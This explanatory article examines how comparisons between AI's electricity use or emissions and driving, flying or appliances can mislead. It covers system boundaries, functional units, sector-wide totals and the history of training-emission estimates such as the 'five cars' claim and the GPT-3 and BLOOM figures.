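# Comparing AI's energy use with driving, flying and other everyday activities: how comparisons mislead and what a fair accounting boundary includes

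## What an AI energy comparison claims

An AI energy comparison sets the electricity use or emissions of an AI system beside those of something familiar, such as a car journey, a flight or a kitchen appliance. People use these comparisons because few people have a feel for the units in which engineers measure energy. One common kind is about creating an AI model, which some people say takes as much energy as a tanker truck full of fuel contains. Another is about using a chatbot, which some people say uses about as much energy as a drive to the grocery store and others say uses far less.

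Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the electricity behind his own programming work and compared it to skipping one drive to the grocery store and cycling there instead. He used agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps and call a model many times for one human instruction. Hunner (2026) reports Couch's estimate as about 1,300 watt-hours (Wh) a day, against 0.3 or 3 Wh for a median chatbot query, depending on the estimate. A chatbot user would have to ask about 430 to 4,300 questions to match Couch's day. The grocery drive can therefore be a fair comparison for someone who uses coding agents as he does, but absurd for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions.

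### Training and inference

The tanker comparison is about training, the computation that creates a model before anyone uses it. Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* describes tens of thousands of specialised computers, typically in a single large data centre, working together for months on huge amounts of data. The final training run is the single successful run that produces the released model. Development compute includes that run and the computation used for experiments, failed runs and models that are never released.

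The grocery comparison covers inference, the computation that answers requests once a model is in use. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are a little shorter than an English word on average, and more tokens mean more computation. "Reasoning" models use more tokens because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, these models used an average of 543.5 extra tokens on simple multiple-choice questions, while standard models used 37.7 in total.

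A model is trained once, but inference continues for as long as people use it. Estimating how much energy training adds to a single question therefore requires amortisation, which means dividing the training energy across all the model's uses. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) report in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* that inference may account for more than 90% of the computing over a language model's life cycle, though companies disclose too little for anyone to be sure.

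### Power, energy and carbon

Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a 10-watt LED bulb uses 10 watt-hours (Wh) of energy in an hour. A full phone charge takes about 8.4 Wh, according to TechRadar's *5 power-hungry appliances that use less energy than generating an image*. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 Wh. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts the average US household at 10,500 kWh a year, so 1 kWh runs such a home for about 50 minutes. A megawatt-hour (MWh), or 1,000 kWh, runs it for five weeks, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh), or 1,000 MWh, runs about 95 such homes for a year.

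Technical writers sometimes confuse power with energy. An article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, compared the energy used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with the fuel burned on transatlantic flights. It estimates that a Boeing 787-9 burns about 54,000 litres on the crossing and that each litre holds roughly 10 kWh of energy, which comes to 540,000 kWh, or 540 MWh, per flight. The article gives the totals as 540 megawatts per flight and 43,000 megawatts for the training run, but megawatts measure the rate of energy use. If both figures are read as megawatt-hours, the training run used as much energy as about 80 flights (43,000 ÷ 540).

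Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates of AI energy use, converts individual use into total power demand. Using 24 Wh a day is equivalent to drawing one watt continuously, so a billion people each using 24 Wh of AI a day would draw an average of one gigawatt, about the output of a large power reactor.

Nearly all estimates rest on two formulas, which Kim and colleagues set out:

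energy = power × time × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 10% to the computers' energy use. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kWh of electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent.

Both formulas can also be worked backwards to check other people's numbers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the company xAI used 246 million hours of H100 chip time and 310 GWh of electricity to train its model Grok 4, which works out to about 1.26 kW per chip. The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, has a power rating of 700 W. Multiplying the chip-hours by that rating gives only 172 GWh, a little over half of Epoch's estimate, because it leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the servers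 and by the building.

Under the second formula, the emissions from those 310 GWh depend heavily on how the electricity is generated. xAI's site in Memphis ran largely on mobile gas turbines, which emit about 490 g per kWh, and Epoch AI estimates that the run emitted about 150,000 tonnes. Masley calculates that the same run would emit about 115,000 tonnes on the average US grid, at 370 g per kWh, and about 62,000 on California's. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) uses a world average of 445 g per kWh, from the International Energy Agency.

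Dividing emissions by energy use gives the assumed carbon intensity of the electricity. Knowable Magazine's *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots* reports Google's figures of 0.24 Wh and 0.03 g of CO2 equivalent for a median text question to its chatbot Gemini. That implies 125 g per kWh, a third of the US average. Google uses market-based accounting, which reflects the clean power it has bought, whereas location-based accounting would reflect the grid that supplies each site.

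### What a figure counts, and per what

The hard part of calculating energy use is deciding which equipment's power and which hours to count, and what to divide the total by. Industrial ecologists have long handled this problem with life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal under two international standards, ISO 14040 and ISO 14044. Two terms from this method are central to any AI energy comparison.

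The system boundary is the list of activities whose energy or emissions a figure counts. Researchers who state it let readers see their choices and dispute them. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a study of a model trained on a French supercomputer, counts the computers, temporary storage, system administration, the secured power supply and the cooling. It also counts a share of embodied emissions, which come from making equipment rather than running it. It leaves out the construction of the building, which is more than 50 years old, and the work of maintenance and other staff, for lack of data.

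The functional unit of an energy figure is what the energy is measured per, such as one prompt, one finished task, one user-year or one mile. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, describe it as a quantitative reference for the value that a process provides. They argue that energy figures can be compared only if they have a standard unit and a consistent boundary. They give the example of the figures OpenAI and Google have published for a chatbot query, where it is unclear what work each company was measuring.

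Bahi shows that much of the public disagreement comes from the choice of boundary and unit. Google gives two figures for the same Gemini prompts, 0.24 Wh when the boundary includes the whole serving system and 0.10 Wh when it includes only the active AI chips. Bahi's reference value is 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 150 Wh for one task handed to a coding agent, about 440 times as much. The agent figure is uncertain because it rests on a single analyst's usage logs, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer span a factor of 100, but the five that describe the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or a typical large-scale service, span only a factor of 1.8. Experts therefore disagree much less about a chat answer than headlines suggest, though three of those five estimates are models of energy use and only one is a measurement, so they could share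 a mistake.

### The parts of a comparison

Each of these claims consists of an AI quantity, an everyday quantity, a boundary around each, a common unit, and a conversion if the two quantities aren't already in that unit.

The *AI Energy Use Fact Sheet* from Cal Poly Humboldt, a Californian university, equates the energy used to drive one mile in an electric car with that of 333 chats. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) quotes a Washington Post piece by Dunn and Zhao in which 100 chatbot questions use roughly as much energy as heating a burrito. Masley has collected dozens of comparisons about training, including one from the Columbia Climate School about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

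| Where the claim appears | AI quantity | Everyday quantity | Unit | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal Poly Humboldt | 333 chats | One mile in an electric car | Wh | None, both sides run on electricity |
| Dunn and Zhao, in Garland and Heneghan | 100 questions | Heating a burrito | Wh | None |
| Columbia Climate School, in Masley | Training GPT-3 | 112 petrol cars driven for a year | Tonnes of CO2 | Electricity to CO2, petrol to CO2 |
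| USENIX | Training GPT-4 | 80 transatlantic flights | MWh | Jet fuel to MWh |

The table has no column for boundaries because one-line claims like these rarely include them. The wording gives a hint at best. "Driving" 112 cars suggests that only fuel is counted, while some versions of the well-known "five cars" claim also count the manufacture of the cars. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), a paper on environmental transparency in AI, says people have misread the "five cars" claim as typical of AI training.

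The AI figure is worth checking even when the unit is simple. The Humboldt sheet assumes 1 Wh per chat, but at Bahi's 0.34 Wh, the same mile would equal about 980 chats. The burrito comparison has a subtler problem because Dunn and Zhao started from a median question. A burrito may well match 100 median questions, but in real use a few very heavy questions raise the average far above the median. A single visible question can also trigger several calls to the model. When Garland and Heneghan modelled a university's use of AI, they found that multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts understated electricity use by a factor of about 3.4. Their simulation relies on many assumed inputs, so the direction of the error is more reliable than its size.

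A comparison can also leave the functional unit of the everyday activity unclear. The Humboldt sheet lists 576 Wh for a mile of flying. By the USENIX fuel figures, a 787-9 uses 54,000 kWh an hour, or close to 100 kWh a mile at about 560 miles an hour. The 576 Wh must therefore be one passenger's share, and a reader who took it as the figure for the whole plane would underestimate its energy use by a factor of more than a hundred.

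The choice of everyday quantity also changes how a claim feels, even when the AI figure stays the same. In Masley's collection, the emissions from training GPT-3 appear as 112 cars driven for a year, the lifetime emissions of eight cars, and 438 drives from New York to San Francisco. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), a study of computing's footprint, equates another training run's emissions with those of 1,900 passengers flying from Beijing to New York, or with 617 years of an average person's emissions. The flight arithmetic is easy to follow, since 11,000 km at 148 g per passenger-kilometre is about 1.6 tonnes per seat.

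### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. A server draws 6,000 W and answers 18,000 chatbot questions an hour in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2. In one hour it uses 6,000 W × 1 h × 1.2 = 7,200 Wh, which is 0.4 Wh per question. Someone who asks 20 questions a day uses 8 Wh, or 0.008 kWh. On a grid that emits 500 g of CO2 per kWh, that is 4 g a day. The same person drives a two-mile round trip to the shops in a petrol car that emits 400 g a mile. The trip emits 800 g, as much CO2 as 200 days of chatbot use.

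If the data centre ran on a mostly hydroelectric grid, at 50 g per kWh, and nothing else changed, the day's questions would emit 0.4 g and the shopping trip would equal 2,000 days of questions. If it stayed on the original grid but each question started an agent that called the model ten times, the day's use would emit 40 g and the trip would equal 20 days. A campaigner could print "20 days" and a company "2,000 days" about the same car, server and 20 questions, and both calculations would be correct.

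Because each part of the comparison can change the answer this much, it is best to check them one at a time. The first is the question the comparison is meant to answer, since it decides what belongs on each side. The next three are what the training figure includes, how that one-off energy use is spread over the model's use, and everything that runs to serve a request. The checker can then choose a unit of use that fits the task, convert electricity and fuel to a common measure, and count the same stages for the car, the flight or the television as for the AI. The last step is to draw one boundary around both sides and see which comparisons still hold.

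## Decide which question the comparison answers

People who compare AI's energy use with driving or flying usually want to know whether they should use the tool, whether the product was worth making, or whether the industry's total electricity use is growing too fast. Each question needs its own pair of figures, and most misleading comparisons take the AI figure from one pair and the everyday figure from another.

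When one person is deciding whether to use an AI tool, the energy their own use adds should be compared with something they already do, such as a shower, a drive or a day's electricity use at home. Ostrovsky estimates in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. An average US household uses about 29,000 Wh a day, so it would have to send more than 400 of these messages a day to add 1%. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares prompts with the 17,000 Wh a day that the average EU resident uses, but that figure includes a share of the electricity used by factories and offices. The same prompts would be a larger share of home use alone.

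A company decides once whether to make a product, for everyone who will use it. If the question is whether an AI model was worth making, the matching comparison is between the emissions from training it and the emissions from making another product with a similar number of users. Even a well-matched comparison covers only emissions, so the answer also depends on how useful the model is.

To judge whether AI's total energy use is growing too fast, we need yearly figures for all models, users and data centres together. These figures are in terawatt-hours (TWh, 1,000 GWh each) and should be compared with other large uses of electricity, such as air conditioning or electric cars, or with what the local grid can supply.

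### One person's car and everyone's model

The most common mismatch is between a product used by hundreds of millions of people and something one person does. Masley traces much of this to a popular chart that compared training a 2019 model, which few people ever used, with one passenger's flight and one car's lifetime. Five years later, articles were still repeating the figures but applying them to ChatGPT.

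The iPhone shows why comparing a product's total emissions with those of cars can mislead an individual buyer. Apple reports emissions of roughly 45 to 59 kg for making each iPhone 16. Masley multiplies a middle value of 52 kg by the 230 million iPhones that Apple shipped in 2024 and gets about 12 million tonnes of CO2. He calls this the footprint of the iPhone 16, but the shipments include every model, so it is closer to the footprint of a year of iPhones. The Columbia Climate School equates GPT-3's 552 tonnes with 112 cars, which implies about 4.9 tonnes per car per year. At that rate, a year of iPhones equals 2.4 million cars. That total sounds terrible, but someone deciding whether to buy a phone needs the 52 kg figure instead. One of those cars emits that much in about four days.

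For flights, the reader also needs to know whether a figure is for one seat or the whole plane. A Cybernews comparison that Masley lists counts seats, so about 500 tonnes, roughly GPT-3's training emissions, equals 600 flights between London and New York. Masley counts whole planes at about 390 tonnes each, so GPT-4's 15,000 tonnes equals only 38 flights from San Francisco to Australia.

### Comparing products with products

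Masley instead treats training as making a product and compares it with making other products that sell in the hundreds of millions. He uses 15,000 tonnes of emissions for GPT-4, a deliberately high estimate, since the Stanford AI Index puts it at 5,184. He calculates that this is about equal to two weeks of Lego production, or to making all the discs and cases for the video game *Grand Theft Auto 5*. It is also less than half a day of iPhone production, which emits 12 million tonnes a year, or about 33,000 a day. Doubling the figure to cover chips, buildings and failed runs still leaves it below one day of iPhone production. Divided among the people who used ChatGPT at the time, it is roughly the emissions from making one CD per person.

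He estimates 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes for current models, with a middle value of 80,000, and equates this to three to four days of iPhone production. By his own numbers, the middle value is about two and a half days and the top of the range just over three and a half. Grok 4, the worst case he found, comes to nearly five. These differences don't change his conclusion that one training run is small compared with making most products that hundreds of millions of people buy.

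This comparison is much fairer than the one with cars, but it favors AI in one respect. Manufacturing accounts for about 80% of an iPhone's lifetime emissions, so the comparison includes most of the phone's footprint. Training is probably the smaller part of a chatbot's footprint, since Kim and colleagues say inference may account for more than 90% of the computing. A boycott would also affect the two differently. Each iPhone that Apple doesn't have to make because nobody buys it avoids about 52 kg of emissions, while staying off ChatGPT can't undo training that has already happened. At most, having fewer users might make the next training run smaller.

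Masley's argument is about consistency. He says people who never worried about Lego have no reason to worry about GPT-4. This argument works against a critic who accepts Lego, but some people object to both. He gives the example of NeurIPS, a large AI conference that he expects to fill 50 planes to Sydney this year. If the average attendee flew from as far away as San Francisco, the travel would emit more than training GPT-4 did, and he notes that few people seem to mind. One of his readers replied that philosophers do argue about conference travel, and that some of them want more meetings online for this reason.

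The product comparison is weakest at accounting for growth. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. If emissions grew at the same rate, they would rise from 80,000 tonnes to more than the iPhone's 12 million in a little over seven years. This is not a forecast, because cleaner electricity or a shortage of chips could break the trend, but "three days of iPhones" could quickly go out of date. The comparison also covers only one model, while companies train many. Masley concedes that all AI training together may rise to whole percentage points of US electricity use within a few years.

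Knowing that training Grok 4 emitted less CO2 than a week of phone manufacturing is even less useful for judging local harm. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so adding up tonnes for phones and models makes sense. But nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, stays near its source. According to Ostrovsky, after xAI installed gas turbines at the Memphis data centre that trained Grok 4, nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

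### What the whole sector uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, produces the most widely used estimates of data centres' total electricity use. The IEA (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, estimated that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of global electricity. It calculates this total from server shipments and the power servers draw, so the figure does not depend on estimates of energy per prompt. Most of the 485 TWh goes to uses other than AI, such as email, film streaming and online banking. Our World in Data, using the IEA's data, puts AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh, or 0.5% of the world's electricity. That is 0.1% to 0.2% of primary energy, which includes the fuel burned in cars, boilers and furnaces.

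Other estimates differ considerably, mostly because they count different things. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts data-centre energy use for 2026. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimates the power that AI systems alone draw and leaves out the emissions from making the equipment. Our World in Data also reports a total from S&P Global that includes cryptocurrency mining.

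| Source | What it counts | When | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres, with cooling, without cryptocurrency | 2025 | 485 TWh |
| S&P Global, in Our World in Data | All data centres, with cryptocurrency | 2025 | 788 TWh |
| Gartner | All data centres | 2026 (forecast) | 565 TWh |
| Our World in Data, from IEA data | AI-focused data centres | 2025 | 155 TWh |
| De Vries-Gao | AI systems, operation only | End of 2025 | Up to 23 GW, or about 200 TWh a year |
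| Ostrovsky | AI computing | Mid-2026 | Tens of GW |

De Vries-Gao estimated that AI systems drew 9.4 GW at the end of 2024 and could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025. The higher figure produces country-sized headlines because it is three-quarters of the UK's average electricity demand of 30.7 GW. His range for the year's emissions, 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of CO2, comes from running each of those levels for twelve months. His estimate is closer to the IEA's than it looks. If demand rose steadily from the lower level to the higher one, it averaged about 16 GW, or 142 TWh over the year, slightly less than the IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres.

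Kolasi and Damiani give higher estimates, attributing to AI roughly 1.1% of global energy demand and 1.2% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2026. They draw a much wider boundary, which includes the supply chain. In *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, Kolasi defends this by analogy with beef, whose water footprint includes the water used for the cow's feed as well as the water the restaurant uses. The boundary is reasonable, but a share calculated this way isn't comparable with a figure for data-centre electricity unless somebody traces the supply chains of the other uses too.

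### Whether it is growing too fast

The IEA's central projection has data-centre electricity use roughly doubling to 950 TWh by 2030, about 3% of the global total, with use by AI-focused centres tripling to 465 TWh. Its other three cases are within about 100 TWh of that, because shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit construction. Ostrovsky instead extrapolates recent growth and finds that US AI data centres alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade. Drawn continuously, that would be 876 TWh a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects for all data centres worldwide. The IEA's projection is more convincing for the next few years, because it accounts for the bottlenecks and growth in 2025 matched the agency's earlier projection. The IEA sees more potential for use to exceed its projections after 2030.

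Developers' announcements are a poor guide to how much electricity data centres will use. In January 2026 the queue of large users asking to connect to the Texas grid, most of them data centres, exceeded 230 GW, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, describes an announced data centre as a claim on power, land and permission, and many such claims never lead to any electricity use.

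Whether AI's electricity demand is growing too fast depends on what else is growing. Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* cites projections in which air conditioning adds 697 TWh of demand by 2030 and electric vehicles add 854 TWh. The IEA's latest figures imply an extra 310 TWh from AI-focused data centres. The IEA's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* attributed more than 40% of the growth in world energy demand to 2035 to cooling, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Data centres account for just under a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, but Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, says they could account for as much as half of the growth in the United States.

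Data centres' share of global electricity use hides how unevenly their demand is distributed. They use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked to connect 16 GW of data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW.

The evidence on household bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found US states with growing demand tended to have lower average prices, because more customers shared the cost of the grid. He also cites a market monitor that blamed data centres for up to a quarter of a 76% jump in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026.

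### The dispute over individual use

Masley and Hannah Ritchie, the data scientist who wrote the Our World in Data article, argue that one person's chatbot use is negligible. Ritchie calculates that 100 questions use about 30 Wh, which the average American uses in just over a minute when industry and offices are included. Their critics answer that the total is what matters. MIT Technology Review wrote in a 2025 investigation of AI's energy use that such tallies "dodge the point", because governments and companies are reshaping the energy system around AI however small a query is. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, accepts the arithmetic for one prompt but objects to using it to dismiss billions of them.

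The two sides agree on more than this suggests. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley replied that his claim covers only individual chatbot use, that he expects AI to become a gigantic part of the grid, and that he wants much tighter regulation of AI companies. The two also make similar calculations. Innes multiplies ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts by Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt and gets 600 MWh a day, which over a year would supply about 21,000 US homes. Masley starts from the magazine's estimate for a billion messages a day plus images and gets 13,700 homes. Innes thinks his total is a lot for one company's text traffic, while Masley points out that his own is less than the town of Lexington, Massachusetts uses.

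Innes is right that small numbers add up, but on these estimates chatbot queries account for only a small share of the sector's electricity. His 600 MWh a day is 0.22 TWh a year, about 0.14% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The IEA assumed much heavier use, with 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, at 1 Wh each. That would take about 3.6 TWh a year, only about 2% of AI data-centre electricity. Ritchie calls the rest the "missing" energy. Even if each query used ten times the IEA's 1 Wh, more than three-quarters would still be missing.

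Company accounts show a similar gap. In *AI Electricity use*, John Q (2026) took the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI spent on serving its customers in 2025, assumed that a quarter of it went on electricity at 10 cents per kWh, and got 20 TWh. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, at 0.34 Wh each, would use only about 0.3 TWh a year. The quarter is a guess and probably too high, since Ostrovsky notes that energy costs AI companies little compared with hardware. But even if electricity were only a fortieth of the spending, the total would be 2 TWh.

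AI companies don't publish a breakdown, so nobody outside them knows where the rest goes. Final training runs for the largest models account for little of it. Grok 4's used 0.31 TWh, though experiments and abandoned models add several times as much. Ritchie thinks the rest most likely goes to AI that people never ask for, such as summaries above search results, social media feeds, advertising and translation, and to business software. Video generation and agents must account for some of it.

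This weakens the call for everyone to ask fewer questions. The IEA's calculation suggests that if everyone stopped typing to chatbots, AI data centres would lose only a few percent of their load. This also limits Masley and Ritchie's claim, because "negligible" fits text chat but not every use of AI. Ritchie calculates that someone who runs agents all day uses about 2.4 kWh, or 7% of the average American's electricity. MIT Technology Review gave an example of a fundraiser whose day of AI use came to 2.9 kWh, and Masley noticed that three short videos made up 98% of it. He said that if the magazine's figure for video was right, people should mostly avoid making videos, though several readers told him they doubted the figure.

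The critics have a better argument than the multiplication. They can argue that a user's few watt-hours matter less than the user's contribution to the growth figures. Companies build data centres for the demand they expect, and today's users help persuade investors to fund them. John Q estimates that the stock market's valuations of AI companies imply growth equal to half of current US electricity demand. He thinks that is impossible and expects the boom to fade, while the people most hostile to AI believe the companies and expect a disaster. The argument is plausible, but a user's effect on growth is much harder to quantify than a prompt's energy use.

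### An appliance and a country

"Less than a household appliance" and "as much as a country" can therefore both be true, partly because multiplying a small amount of energy across many people makes almost any habit look enormous. Our World in Data estimates that one minute in an electric shower uses about 160 Wh. If a billion people each showered for one more minute a day, they would use an extra 58 TWh a year, about 16 times the IEA's figure for 10 billion daily chatbot queries.

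The two statements also describe different things. The appliance comparison covers one chat message, while the country comparison covers all AI systems or, when the country is Germany, all data centres, which use two-thirds of their electricity for things other than AI. Dividing the 155 TWh used by AI-focused centres by the number of ChatGPT prompts would give 170 Wh per prompt, about 500 times OpenAI's own figure. A person who felt guilty on that basis would be taking the blame for other uses of AI, such as advertising.

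Knowing that one prompt uses little energy also doesn't help a grid operator, who has to supply the power for many prompts in one place. Ritchie points out that if a handful of towns had to supply the electricity for all the world's microwaves, kettles and washing machines, their grids would struggle too, even though each kettle uses very little.

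## Find out what a training figure counts

Most claims about training energy trace back to one of a few published estimates, and a reader can usually tell which from the number. A figure near 626,000 pounds, 284 tonnes or "five cars" comes from a 2019 paper. A figure of 552 tonnes or 1,287 MWh is for GPT-3, about 50 GWh or 15,000 tonnes is for GPT-4, and 310 GWh or 154,000 tonnes is for Grok 4. The reader can then find the number in the original, redo the multiplication and list what the energy covers. Some figures cover only the AI chips. Others add the rest of the servers, the building, the manufacture of the hardware, or the experiments before the final run. For BLOOM, an open model with unusually good records, the widest boundary gives five times the emissions of the narrowest.

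### Where "five cars" came from

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing), estimated the electricity used to train several language models. They ran each model for up to a day on one to three graphics chips, recorded the power draw, and scaled it up to the number of chips and hours the model's developers had reported. They then applied a PUE of 1.58, the global average for data centres in 2018, and converted the electricity to emissions using the US average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kWh.

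Their smallest result was for the base version of the Transformer, a translation model with 65 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers a model learns. Eight chips drew 1,416 W for 12 hours:

1.416 kW × 12 h × 1.58 = 27 kWh

27 kWh × 0.954 lb = 26 lb of CO2

Emissions came to 192 pounds for training the larger Transformer and 1,438 pounds for BERT, the highest of the ordinary training runs. By the paper's figure, an average car emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, so none of these runs came close to a car's lifetime emissions.

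The 626,155 pounds belongs to a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out thousands of model designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to improve the Transformer, and they reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the larger Transformer, which needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight chips:

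979,000,000 × 84 ÷ 300,000 = 274,120 hours

1.515 kW × 274,120 h × 1.58 = 656,000 kWh

656,000 kWh × 0.954 lb = 626,000 lb, or 284 tonnes

The search's emissions equal the lifetime emissions of five cars and are about 24,000 times the figure for the base Transformer. The paper's opening table makes the search easy to confuse with an ordinary training run because it lists one directly below the other, under the heading "Training one model (GPU)".

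### An 88-fold correction

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and the group included the people who had run the search.

Most of the gap came from Strubell and colleagues' assumption that every test in the search used the full-size model. To save computing, Google's researchers had tested the designs on a small stand-in model and scaled up only the best ones. Each step on the small model took 2.3 times less computing and processed an eighth as much text, so the assumption inflated the estimate by a factor of 18.7. Correcting it brings 284 tonnes down to 15.2.

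The rest, a factor of nearly five, came from the hardware and the building. Strubell and colleagues had assumed ordinary graphics chips in an average data centre. Google used its own chips, called TPUs, which did 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy, in a Georgia data centre with a PUE of 1.10. The search kept 200 of these chips busy for 6.8 days:

200 chips × 163 h × 0.208 kW × 1.10 = 7,500 kWh

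7,500 kWh × 0.431 kg = 3.2 tonnes

Google has an interest in a low number, and only Google had the power measurements. But the 18.7 figure can be checked against the published description of the search, although Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered across several parts of it. The detailed table in the 2019 paper also has a second line for the search, which lists 32,623 hours on a single TPU but no emissions, because Google had not published the chip's power draw. Using the 208 W that Patterson and colleagues later measured, and keeping all the other 2019 assumptions, gives about 10,000 pounds of emissions, or 8% of the figure for one car.

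Patterson and colleagues also object to counting a search in every model's total. Developers run one search for a type of problem and then reuse the design it finds, much as a manufacturer might use a supercomputer once to design a light bulb and then sell millions of them. They calculate that reusing this design in one later Google chatbot, Meena, avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search emitted.

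### How the claim reached GPT-3

MIT Technology Review covered the 2019 paper under a headline that equated training a single AI model with five cars. Later in the article, the reporter explained that the figure came from the architecture search and that training BERT had emitted only about 1,400 pounds. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Strubell and three co-authors trace the claim's spread to a tweet in which one of the 2019 authors shared the table with the car comparison. The paper was written for specialists who would have known what an architecture search was, but most people who shared the tweet weren't specialists.

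Strubell and her co-authors examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, published by April 2025, and found that nine repeated the "five cars" comparison. Three-quarters gave an energy figure for a ChatGPT question without mentioning its uncertainty or, in many cases, its source. Masley's collection includes a marketing agency's claim that attributes 626,000 pounds of emissions to GPT-3 and an article in the journal *Scientific Reports* that equates GPT-3 with five cars. Strubell and colleagues' estimate cannot be for GPT-3, because they published it in June 2019 and OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020.

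The five-car figure is 88 times too high for the search it described, but far too low for the large models people now apply it to. GPT-3's 552 tonnes is nearly twice that figure, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family of models, or about 200 cars.

Old figures stay in use partly because companies publish few new ones. Strubell and her co-authors reviewed 754 notable AI models released since 2010 and found that direct disclosure of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. By early 2025, most new models came with too little information for outsiders even to estimate either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, lists ten, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, that reveal none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

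### From chips to factories

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives two totals for the model's final training run, about 25 and about 50 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The larger total uses a wider accounting boundary.

The 25 tonnes covers the chips alone. The run took 1.08 million chip-hours, and the chips have a rated power of 400 W, so they used 433 MWh. France's mostly nuclear grid emitted 57 g per kWh, which gives 24.7 tonnes.

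Idle power adds 14.6 tonnes. Luccioni and colleagues measured the cluster in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Switching the servers on without giving them work added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added 109 kW. They counted the first two amounts, 91 kW in total, as idle power, which came to 257 MWh over the 118-day run.

Making the hardware adds the last 11.2 tonnes. The paper spreads the emissions from manufacturing the servers and chips over six years of use and assigns BLOOM a share based on the hours it used them. This leaves out network switches and cooling equipment, and the chip figure is a low estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish one. The three items total 50.5 tonnes, which excludes experiments and failed runs.

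Even these careful figures are less certain than they look. Luccioni and colleagues used rated power for the chips and measured power for everything else. Using the measured 109 kW throughout would cut the chips' electricity to about 307 MWh and the total to about 43 tonnes. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, gave a higher total of 81 tonnes for the same run because it attributed 45 tonnes to idle power.

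Hardware manufacture accounts for 22% of the total here mainly because French electricity is so clean. At the US average of 429 g per kWh that Patterson and colleagues used, the same run's electricity would have emitted about 296 tonnes, and manufacture would have made up less than 4% of the total.

The GPT-3 figure has a different boundary. OpenAI had published the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, 3.14 × 10²³. It also told Patterson and colleagues that each chip performed 24.6 trillion a second and drew 330 W, including its share of the server's memory, fans and processors:

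3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 24.6 trillion per second = 3.546 million chip-hours

3.546 million h × 0.33 kW × 1.10 PUE = 1,287 MWh

1,287 MWh × 429 g per kWh = 552 tonnes

The number of chips doesn't affect the total, because half as many would have run for twice as long. The weakest input is the carbon intensity, because Patterson and colleagues didn't know how clean the electricity at Microsoft's data centre was and used the US average. They also left out hardware manufacture and experiments.

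Some articles give 502 tonnes for GPT-3 instead. That matches a table by Luccioni and colleagues, who removed the 10% building overhead from GPT-3's emissions to compare them with those of other models. They left the overhead in the energy figure, 1,287 MWh, so the two figures have different boundaries. In the same table, GPT-3's energy use is three times BLOOM's 433 MWh, but BLOOM's figure covers only the chips. With idle power included, BLOOM used 690 MWh, a little over half as much as GPT-3.

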